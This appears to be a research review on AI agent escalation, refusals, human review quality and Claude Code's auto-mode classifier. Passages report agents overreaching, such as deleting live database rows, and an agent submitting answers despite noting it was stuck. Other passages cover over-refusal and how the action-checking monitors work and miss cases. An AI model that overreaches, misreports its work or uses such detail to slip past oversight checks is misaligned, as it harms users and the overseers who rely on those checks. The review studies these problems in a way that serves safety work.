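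DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, with no missing or contradictory information. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The researchers used a fifth set, of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, only as a side check. For loans, a prediction counted as correct if it matched the lender's decision, even if the lender had made a mistake.

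In each case, the model first read the facts and made a prediction. It then saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. In most runs, the prompt also included a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the hint to see how sure a model had to be before it acted alone. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold.

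| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right, according to the fitted line. Some of the real curves went up and down, so the thresholds are approximate, but the differences between models are still large enough to matter. With a $4 review and a $40 error, the shop's threshold should be 90%. At 70% accuracy, GPT-5-mini would mostly act alone, at an average cost of $12 per case. GPT-5-nano's threshold is close to 90%, but only by coincidence, since nobody had told it the costs. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

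To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint. If a model then escalated 30% of cases, they took its estimate to be the accuracy at which it had escalated 30% with the hint. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method assumes that the hint affects only the model's estimate of its accuracy. If the mere presence of a hint also makes a model less likely to escalate, the inferred estimate will be off.

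Overconfidence did not always make models act more often. Mixtral 8x7B escalated often even though its escalation rate implied an estimated accuracy of 97%. A company therefore has to measure a model's confidence and its threshold for escalating separately.

### Stated costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

The researchers then told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the better choice by this measure.

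| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first row is a weak baseline, because a model that doesn't know the costs can match a 75% threshold only by chance. Comparing the second and fourth rows is more useful. Qwen had the cost figures in both, but used them well only when it could also reason. With reasoning but no cost figures, Qwen predicted more accurately but escalated less, so its choices didn't improve.

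Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and escalate if the result is above 1. With 91% accuracy and errors that cost 4 times as much as a review, the result is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, so the model should act. If errors cost 20 times as much, the result is 1.8 and it should escalate. The trained model chose correctly in every case except one where both options cost the same. It also scored 100% on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

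The model could score perfectly because the prompt stated the accuracy, the one number that is hard to know. When the researchers removed this hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. Its score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The invented number often did no harm when the cost ratio was extreme. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold for acting is 98%, so the model escalates whether it assumes 75% or 85%. If an error costs only twice as much, the threshold is 50%, so it acts either way. But at a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, the bottom of the invented range, so the model almost always acted and was right only 48–68% of the time.

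Training can therefore teach a model the escalation rule, but the shop still has to supply accuracy figures for each type of case from its own records.

### Noticing a problem and weighing a risk

AgentAbstain tests whether an agent recognizes a reason to stop, while the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju test whether a model weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of a review. The shop's agent needs both abilities. If a customer reports that a $15 lamp never arrived but the courier has a signature, the agent first has to notice the conflict. But if only 20% of such claims are false, paying the claim without a review loses $3 on average, less than the $4 cost of a review. AgentAbstain ignores the amount at stake, so it would count that payment as a failure. The two studies have no model in common, so they can't show whether models that are good at one task are also good at the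 other.

Neither study tests what the reviewer does next. A run in AgentAbstain ends when the agent stops, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count the person's recorded decision as correct. If the agent sent the manager a misleading summary, or the manager approved without reading it, neither score would change.

The burden of a review also depends on who else is waiting for the reviewer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent that has finished its other work and still lacks a fact should use the number of failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask. An agent with more work left may be right to ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits for an answer. Asking sooner adds to the demand on the person,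 so a rule that suits each agent alone can overload the reviewer they share.

### Asking for help halfway through

Newer benchmarks let agents ask a simulated person questions and then continue. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 coding and database tasks. Agents could ask for these facts with a tool called `ask_human`. A language model answered, giving the missing fact if the question targeted it and otherwise replying that the question was irrelevant. The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

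| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, had to ask | Coding, all facts given | Coding, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The drop in success rate exaggerates how poorly the agents asked for missing facts, because lacking one fact is enough to fail a task. Claude obtained 61.2% of the missing facts in the database tasks. If its chance were the same for every fact, it would obtain all four facts in a typical task 14% of the time, and at least once in three independent attempts 36% of the time. That is close to its actual success rate of 39.3%. The GPT models, by contrast, rarely asked at all.

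Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When the researchers removed Claude's access to the database, leaving only the written task, the share of missing facts it obtained fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps. Claude also did not always stop when it noticed a gap. In 45% of one class of its failures, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

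Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a missing fact, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of facts it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in coding tasks, and vice versa. This reward trains the choice to ask, whereas DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used fine-tuning to train the weighing of costs.

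Newer models do much better on this benchmark. Scale Labs lists scores of 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.89 for MuseSpark 1.3 and 65.32 for GPT-6 Astra. All three are well above Claude Opus 4.6's 39.3% success rate on database tasks. They are also above the 57.5% it scored on those tasks for the benchmark's combined measure of how many facts an agent obtains and how many of its questions are relevant. Liu and colleagues tested models about as old as those in the table, so those models' scores may be out of date too.

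### Judging that one should ask, and asking

Another weakness of the two-step method is that it invites the model to consider escalating, which doesn't happen when an agent is working on a task. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared the two situations in 48 scenarios with ten models: three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Sol and Terra), two sizes of GPT-OSS (20B and 120B), Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one setting, the model saw a proposed action and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In the other, it received the same scenario as a task and had to use tools.

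All ten models asked the user less often when they did the work themselves than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question to the user. The cause is unclear because the settings differ in several ways. For example, the working agent never saw the proposed action and may sometimes have picked a safer one that needed no permission. Still, a company can't use a model's answer to "implement or escalate?" to predict what its agent will do.

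Across five equivalent wordings of the question, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS 20B. The implicit thresholds that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured may also depend on the wording of their prompt.

Models did far better when a written policy covered the case. Pochampally gave three models explicit rules about when to act and when to ask, and they chose correctly in at least 97% of cases. The few errors were unnecessary questions. People disagree more when there is no rule. The three students who labeled the scenarios all gave the same answer in only 79 of 156. A shop that writes down its $100 limit therefore removes a decision that both models and people make inconsistently.

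Pochampally also gave a fixed reply of "yes" whenever a task ended with a question from the agent. The agent then took the action in 97.5% of cases where it had asked a simple permission question, but in only 33.3% where it had asked about timing, since "yes" doesn't answer "now or tomorrow?". An agent that needs approval for the $400 refund should therefore ask the manager to approve one action, stating the amount and the order number, so that a yes or a no is a complete answer.

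## Experiments with the people who are refused, asked or made to review

A manager's approval of a request, even a well-worded one, is worth little if the manager hasn't read it. Researchers have therefore given people refusals, questions and approval prompts and recorded how they respond.

### Reactions to different kinds of refusal

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two early studies, one on requests that a model lacks the ability to fulfill and one on requests that its rules forbid. Participants rated four styles of refusal: a brief one with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something else. They found the brief refusals significantly more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked being diverted.

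Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, measured such effects with 480 people in the United States. Each participant played a role in eight short exchanges with a chatbot, for example asking for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book or as someone who wanted to offend a group with them. The chatbot gave a prepared reply, which the participant rated on scales from 1 to 7. Full answers scored about 5.5 for satisfaction. The table shows how far ratings of the other replies differed from those of full answers.

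| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 |
| Refusal that offers related information | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 |
| General information only | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 |

Adding a reason recovered about 0.8 points of satisfaction, while giving safe, general information recovered about 2. But the researchers designed the general replies to be vague and to avoid mentioning the refusal. This means participants rated a reply that hid its refusal as slightly more transparent than one that explained it.

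This makes the result harder to apply. The closest comparison is with the refusals that offered related information, which also directed people to something safe but were openly refusals. They reduced satisfaction almost twice as much. Part of that gap may be because they only offered the information instead of supplying it, and part because people noticed the refusal. A shop can't honestly rely on customers failing to notice a refusal. A customer who asks for a refund and receives general facts about how refunds work may think that the money is coming.

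Participants' assigned motives explained almost none of the variation in their satisfaction. People playing someone with a harmful purpose also preferred full answers. Compared with a full answer, general information lowered satisfaction by 0.76 points for harmless motives and by about 2.05 for harmful ones. It was still the best-liked way to refuse in both cases, but the difference qualifies Zheng and colleagues' description of it as a robust strategy whatever the user's motive.

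All the requests also sounded innocent on their own, so most refusals would have looked like over-refusals to anyone who didn't know the motive. The researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in their roles. Someone pretending to want jokes for a malicious purpose may have reacted mainly as if an innocent request had been refused.

### Explanations wear thin

Customers may forgive one refusal in a long conversation more easily than several. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this with 599 people, who each read 18 general-knowledge questions with prepared replies. The system refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Some groups saw refusals with no reason given, while others were also told that the system had found too little relevant information or conflicting information. Half of the remaining replies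 were right and half were wrong.

| Satisfaction with refusals (1 to 5) | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 questions | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 questions | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement in the bottom row could be due to chance, so Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when refusals are infrequent. Repetition may also have made the explanations less helpful. People who met four refusals saw each of the two stock reasons twice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more refusals from the effect of seeing the same reason again. A shop could avoid the repetition by giving the date the return window closed instead of a standard line about policy.

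Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Average satisfaction was 3.38 for the system that never refused and gave nine wrong answers, and 3.21 for the one that refused twice with a reason and gave eight. The difference is small and only just statistically significant. Participants also did not consider a system's other answers more accurate when it occasionally refused.

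Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty gave refusing systems lower overall ratings than other participants did, and they were also less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. A company that cut refusals to please these users would expose them to more errors that they are bad at spotting.

The participants in this experiment had not asked the questions themselves and did not have to act on the answers. If an agent guessed a return deadline and a customer missed it as a result, the customer would probably rate the answer much lower than when they first read it.

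### Refusals in conversations about mental health

When people in distress ask a chatbot for help, a refusal can affect more than their opinion of the chatbot. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had been refused.

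Both groups rated example refusals on a 7-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, but the sample was so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, where people mostly report bad experiences, so the ratings can't show how often refusals do harm. The interviews are more useful because they describe what went wrong.

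One user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He would have preferred it to ask what he meant. Other users and several professionals also wanted chatbots to ask for clarification before refusing. One professional said that clinicians assess suicidal thoughts by asking about a plan and the means to carry it out, and raise their level of concern with each answer. A chatbot can't ask these questions if it refuses at the first alarming word.

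Opinions differed on referrals to outside help. One user, who lived ten minutes from a crisis center, was angry and sad when ChatGPT sent him for help, but later thought it had been right. Another feared that calling a crisis line could bring the police to her door. The professionals still generally supported referrals, because they considered a chatbot's own advice too unpredictable. One suggested asking the person which of two crisis services they would rather use, so that they still have a choice.

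The same user who feared the crisis line had come to prefer blunt refusals, because gentler ones, worked into an otherwise normal reply, made it harder for her to tell what was going on. Her preference conflicts with the high ratings for vague replies in *Let Them Down Easy!*, but participants there saw a vague reply only once and had no continuing relationship with the chatbot. One interview can't outweigh ratings from 480 participants, but it suggests a problem that ratings of single exchanges would miss.

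She also liked a message in which Replika, a companion chatbot, apologized that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". This doesn't blame the user, whereas 70% of the refusals that Li and colleagues coded called the request wrong. But if a rule had ended the conversation, the reason given was false. Stating the limit plainly, for example that the service doesn't discuss medication doses, would avoid both blaming the user and giving a false reason.

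Conversation often continues after a refusal, and researchers have begun to measure what happens then. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) counts how many times, up to ten, a user can turn down outside help before the chatbot stops recommending it. The count describes chatbots' behavior. It would take an experiment with people to learn whether the tenth recommendation leads anyone to call for help or only drives them away.

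### Satisfaction when the refusal is right

Someone who wants another customer's address will be unhappy with any correct reply. If the shop judged its agent by satisfaction alone, it would conclude that the agent should hand over the address. Participants similarly preferred full answers to requests with harmful purposes, and preferred a wrong answer to no answer. The shop therefore needs to use its policy to decide whether a refusal was right before it looks at how the customer felt.

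Satisfaction is still useful for comparing two wordings of the same correct refusal, but the time of the survey matters, as the user who changed his mind about ChatGPT's referral shows. The shop would do better to measure whether customers understood the refusal and could act on it. Suppose it declines 200 late returns, telling half of the customers only that the return window has closed and the other half also that the manufacturer's warranty still applies. If 20 customers in the first group and 55 in the second then make a warranty claim, the second wording is better, even if both groups are equally annoyed.

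Surveys should separate customers who were wrongly refused from those who were correctly refused, because dissatisfaction in the first group is evidence of the mistake. Combining the groups would hide that evidence, since more correct refusals could lower satisfaction as much as more wrong ones.

### Questions can make people check less

Users tend to like being asked for clarification. Participants in the image experiment by Pranav M R and colleagues also got better results with fewer questions. But people may relax once they have answered a question, which could cancel some of the benefit.

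Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people who made everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Each person completed three scenarios. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before responding, and responded to the others at once. Participants had a written list of three requirements for each scenario, and in two of the three scenarios the assistant's response broke one of them.

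In the smart-lock scenario, for example, someone had to install the lock within a week, and the assistant could ask whether users wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. If a user preferred an installer, the assistant could still recommend one who would come too late. Participants could catch this mistake by comparing the response with the list.

Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time on the response, asked for fewer changes, and more often accepted it unchanged, including when it contained a mistake. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect. Within this group, people accepted mistakes more often on topics the assistant had asked about. They seem to have treated the question as a sign that the assistant had taken care of that topic.

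The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being asked, because the assistant also used people's answers to tailor its responses, and the better fit may itself have made people less watchful. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because questions and tailored responses come together in real use. The decisions were also imaginary, so they had no consequences for the participants.

In the shop, a customer who has just told the agent which of two lamps arrived broken may not notice that the agent is about to refund the wrong amount. After the customer answers, the agent should repeat the item, the order number and the amount so that the customer can check them, and the payment system should check the amount against the order. The payment system's check matters more, because the experiment suggests that many customers won't check the details.

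In *Is That Clear?*, the assistant always asked two questions before it answered, so the study doesn't compare different numbers of questions or different times to ask them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) had people discuss their own health questions with two assistants in random order, an ordinary one and one designed to ask about their situation. One version of the paper's design shows the current answer beside the clarifying questions, so people can get help before they reply. The survey covered satisfaction, including how relevant the questions were and how efficiently people got useful information. This kind of comparison can show which assistant people prefer, but not whether a third question is worth asking.

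There is therefore little evidence on how many questions to ask people, or when. Earlier studies that Zheng and colleagues review found that good questions helped people search for information while poor ones hindered them, and that questions could raise trust but also demand more mental effort. Gulati and colleagues report detailed results on timing, but their agents received facts at fixed points rather than by asking a person. A shop that wants to know whether customers will answer three questions has to test it, and should measure abandoned conversations as well as satisfaction.

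### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Refused customers usually know that something went wrong, but a reviewer who approves a harmful action may never learn that it was harmful. Researchers therefore have to plant harmful actions and see whether reviewers stop them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users to approve individual actions. In auto mode, a classifier checks the actions instead and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. They compared each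 tester's decision with the classifier's.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier caught 937 (89%). If both had checked every command and either could block it, they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. A person who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, but the experiment didn't include that condition.

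Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person over time. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

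Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses by Anthropic's testers. Their catch rate was only 17% at the start, while that of Turan's simulated reviewer started at 100% and never fell below 20%. Even with enough breaks to stay as alert as they were at the start, reviewers like Anthropic's testers would still approve five out of six dangerous commands.

The experiment could have made people look worse than they are, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose. A developer with a live customer database would probably read more carefully, although Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, most of them presumably harmless. On the other hand, being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual.

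Anthropic was also testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and had an interest in the result. A company that picks both the dangerous commands and the classifier can pick commands that suit the classifier, even without meaning to. The comparison lacks a false-positive rate for the same sessions, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier would have stopped.

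The low human score is harder to dismiss than the classifier's high one because it doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. An independent pilot for *Is That Clear?* had a similar result. In it, 21 people each examined one response that broke a stated requirement and one with a factual error. Six noticed the broken requirement, and only one noticed the factual error, even though they could look up the sources. The pilot was small, and the tasks are too different to compare the rates directly. Still, most people in both groups missed the mistake, though neither group was overworked the way a busy manager is.

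A shop cannot infer from either experiment what share of bad refunds its managers would catch. A manager knows the products, is accountable for the money, and may see 20 requests a day rather than dozens an hour. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reasons that win agreement

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on two related problems. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *anchoring*, people agree with a system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. An approval prompt encourages both, because the agent has already chosen the action and the reviewer only has to approve it.

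Mitchell and colleagues also argue that reviewing automated work gradually weakens the skills that reviewers need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets for the moment when it fails. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so applying it to people who approve agents' actions is partly an inference. The inference is plausible for the shop, since a manager who no longer handles ordinary refunds will see fewer photos of real damage and may find a fake one harder to spot.

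Having the agent explain itself may not solve this problem. According to the experiments that Zheng, Zheng and colleagues review, explanations can make people accept more of a system's recommendations, both right and wrong, without improving the joint result. The invented figures below show how this can happen when a manager reviews 100 claims and the agent's recommendation is right in 80 of them.

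| Manager's decisions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right recommendation (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Rejects a wrong recommendation (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Agrees with the agent (of 100) | 82 | 94 |
| Decides correctly (of 100) | 82 | 82 |

With explanations, the manager's agreement with the agent rises by 12 points, but the manager makes as many mistakes as before. The manager wrongly overrules the agent 2 times instead of 8, and wrongly follows it 16 times instead of 10. If the shop had asked for human review mainly to catch the agent's errors, the explanations would have made the review worse. A shop that tracks only how often managers agree with the agent would still record an improvement.

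In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased people's reliance on a model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. People can check an answer against a source, whereas an explanation comes from the same system that made the mistake. But both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, so a reviewer who is given a list of sources may stop looking for what is missing from it.

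Making people think before they accept advice can also reduce overreliance, but they tend to like it less. Refusals create the same conflict between satisfaction and good decisions. Managers will probably prefer whatever review screen lets them finish fastest, so the shop shouldn't choose the screen by asking which one they like.

Experiments have also found that people rely less on an answer that begins with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". That helps only if the agent uses the phrase when it is more likely to be wrong.

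### What to put in a review request

These findings suggest an order for the manager's screen as well as its contents. For the $400 sofa, it could look like this.

| Step | What the manager sees or does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact action: refund $400 for order 7731 to the original card | Makes clear what a "yes" will do |
| 2 | The order record, the customer's message and both photos | Lets the manager check the claim directly |
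| 3 | `AMOUNT_ABOVE_LIMIT`, triggered by the payment system | Explains why the case arrived without suggesting an answer |
| 4 | Anything the agent could not confirm, such as whether the shop already sent a replacement | Points to what is missing |
| 5 | The manager enters a first decision | Limits anchoring |
| 6 | The agent's summary and recommendation | May reveal something the manager overlooked |

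The agent's reason code and its recommendation should appear in separate places. The code identifies the question the manager has to answer, which here is whether the shop should pay more than the agent's limit. The recommendation gives the agent's answer. A code such as `VALID_CLAIM_NEEDS_APPROVAL` would combine the two, so the manager would read the agent's conclusion before seeing the photos.

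Entering a first decision takes time, and a manager with a long queue may start typing "approve" automatically. The shop could require a first decision only above a certain sum and let managers decide smaller cases in one step. A manager who switches to the agent's view after step 6 in every disputed case adds little, unless the agent keeps turning out to be right.

Sending reviewers fewer, larger decisions might also help. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. They may reject plans because they want something different, not because they spot a danger, so this doesn't prove that people review plans better. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. So if a manager approves a plan to refund one sofa and collect it, the payment system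 should block any payment the plan doesn't include.

None of the experiments tested this layout on managers who approve refunds, but the shop can. It could add 100 invented claims with known flaws to the ordinary queue, set the payment system never to pay them, and show the agent's recommendation first in a random half and last in the other half. If managers catch 10 of the 50 flawed claims when the recommendation comes first and 20 of 50 when it comes last, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The shop should also have someone recheck a sample of the genuine claims that managers refuse, in case the managers are catching flawed claims by refusing too many claims overall.

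## Records and incidents from deployed systems

A company that runs an agent has records of millions of real decisions but usually doesn't know which were mistakes, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the dangerous command and know the right answer. Anthropic has published figures on how often its coding agent asks questions and how often users interrupt it or approve its actions. Averages like these can hide serious failures, as incidents at Anthropic, Waymo and OpenAI show.

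### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. It counted questions and interruptions by turn, the period from when Claude starts working until it stops. Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A software vendor's summary of the study, Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

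These rates don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it acts, may affect how often it stops. The two rates also affect each other, because a user who has just answered a question has less reason to interrupt.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
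|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
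| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The lists cover only common reasons, so they don't add up to 100%. Claude assigned the reasons by reading each pause or interruption afterwards and grouping similar ones, so the actual causes may differ. The most common reason for interrupting, to supply missing context, is still useful to developers because it suggests the agent may have failed to ask for something it needed.

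People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. This kind of oversight requires sustained attention, which gets harder as turns get longer. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

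Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) looked irreversible, and the involvement figures don't show whether a person checked them.

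### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many people click without reading, though it also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

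Suppose two people each review 1,000 prompts, of which 30 are harmful. One reads every prompt, and the other rejects 3% at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts rejected (of 30) | 30 | 1 |
| Harmless prompts rejected (of 970) | 0 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. The mix of prompts may also have changed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, so Claude's prompts to them no longer covered the same actions.

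Users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans no more carefully than single prompts, since a plan contains many steps and rejecting any one of them means rejecting the plan. If a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of rejecting a 16-step plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%.

Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. The best evidence on how much attention people pay to these prompts is still the study in which testers blocked only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

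### Auto mode and review by exception

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with *review by exception*, in which software clears routine cases and people see only the rest. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several Anthropic subscription plans since August 14, 2026. Anthropic describes the process as follows.

1. Fixed rules allow routine actions, such as reading files and editing files within the project. The user can inspect those edits later and undo them.
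2. A fast check looks at every other action and answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the fast check flags an action, a slower check rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the slower check also objects, the agent receives the denial with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the user takes over. If no user is available, the software ends the session.

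Both checks see the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that the agent could not argue the checks into a bad decision. In its tests, a version that also saw the agent's messages and tool results performed worse on real cases of overreach. Showing a manager the photos of the sofa before the agent's recommendation has a similar purpose.

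The slower check prevents many false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through.

| Test | Fast check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check cuts the number of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 850 to 40 in every 10,000. The tradeoff is missed overreach, and its rate is less certain. The check missed 17% of 52 cases, or about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also come only from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

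In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully read every prompt.

Returning denials to the agent matters because even a low error rate adds up. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong denial. If each one stopped the work, long tasks would rarely finish without interruption. Reaching the limit of 20 denials through errors alone would take about 5,000 checked actions on average, so if a session reaches it sooner, there is probably a real problem or a check that keeps misjudging the same kind of action. But users may never learn of a wrong denial that the agent worked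 around, so the company should log every denial, including those that never reached a person.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result is encouraging, but people choose their own mode, and the two groups may do different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented no harm.

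### Finding mistakes among cleared cases

At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. A denial rate can't establish either claim, because it counts right and wrong denials together and leaves out any dangerous actions the check allowed.

Escalation rates have the same limitation. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests in a month, sends 500 to managers and decides 9,500 itself. The escalation rate is 5% whether the agent should have escalated 20 more cases or 900 more. Managers can judge the 500 cases they receive, but someone has to review cases from the other 9,500 to find any that the agent should have escalated.

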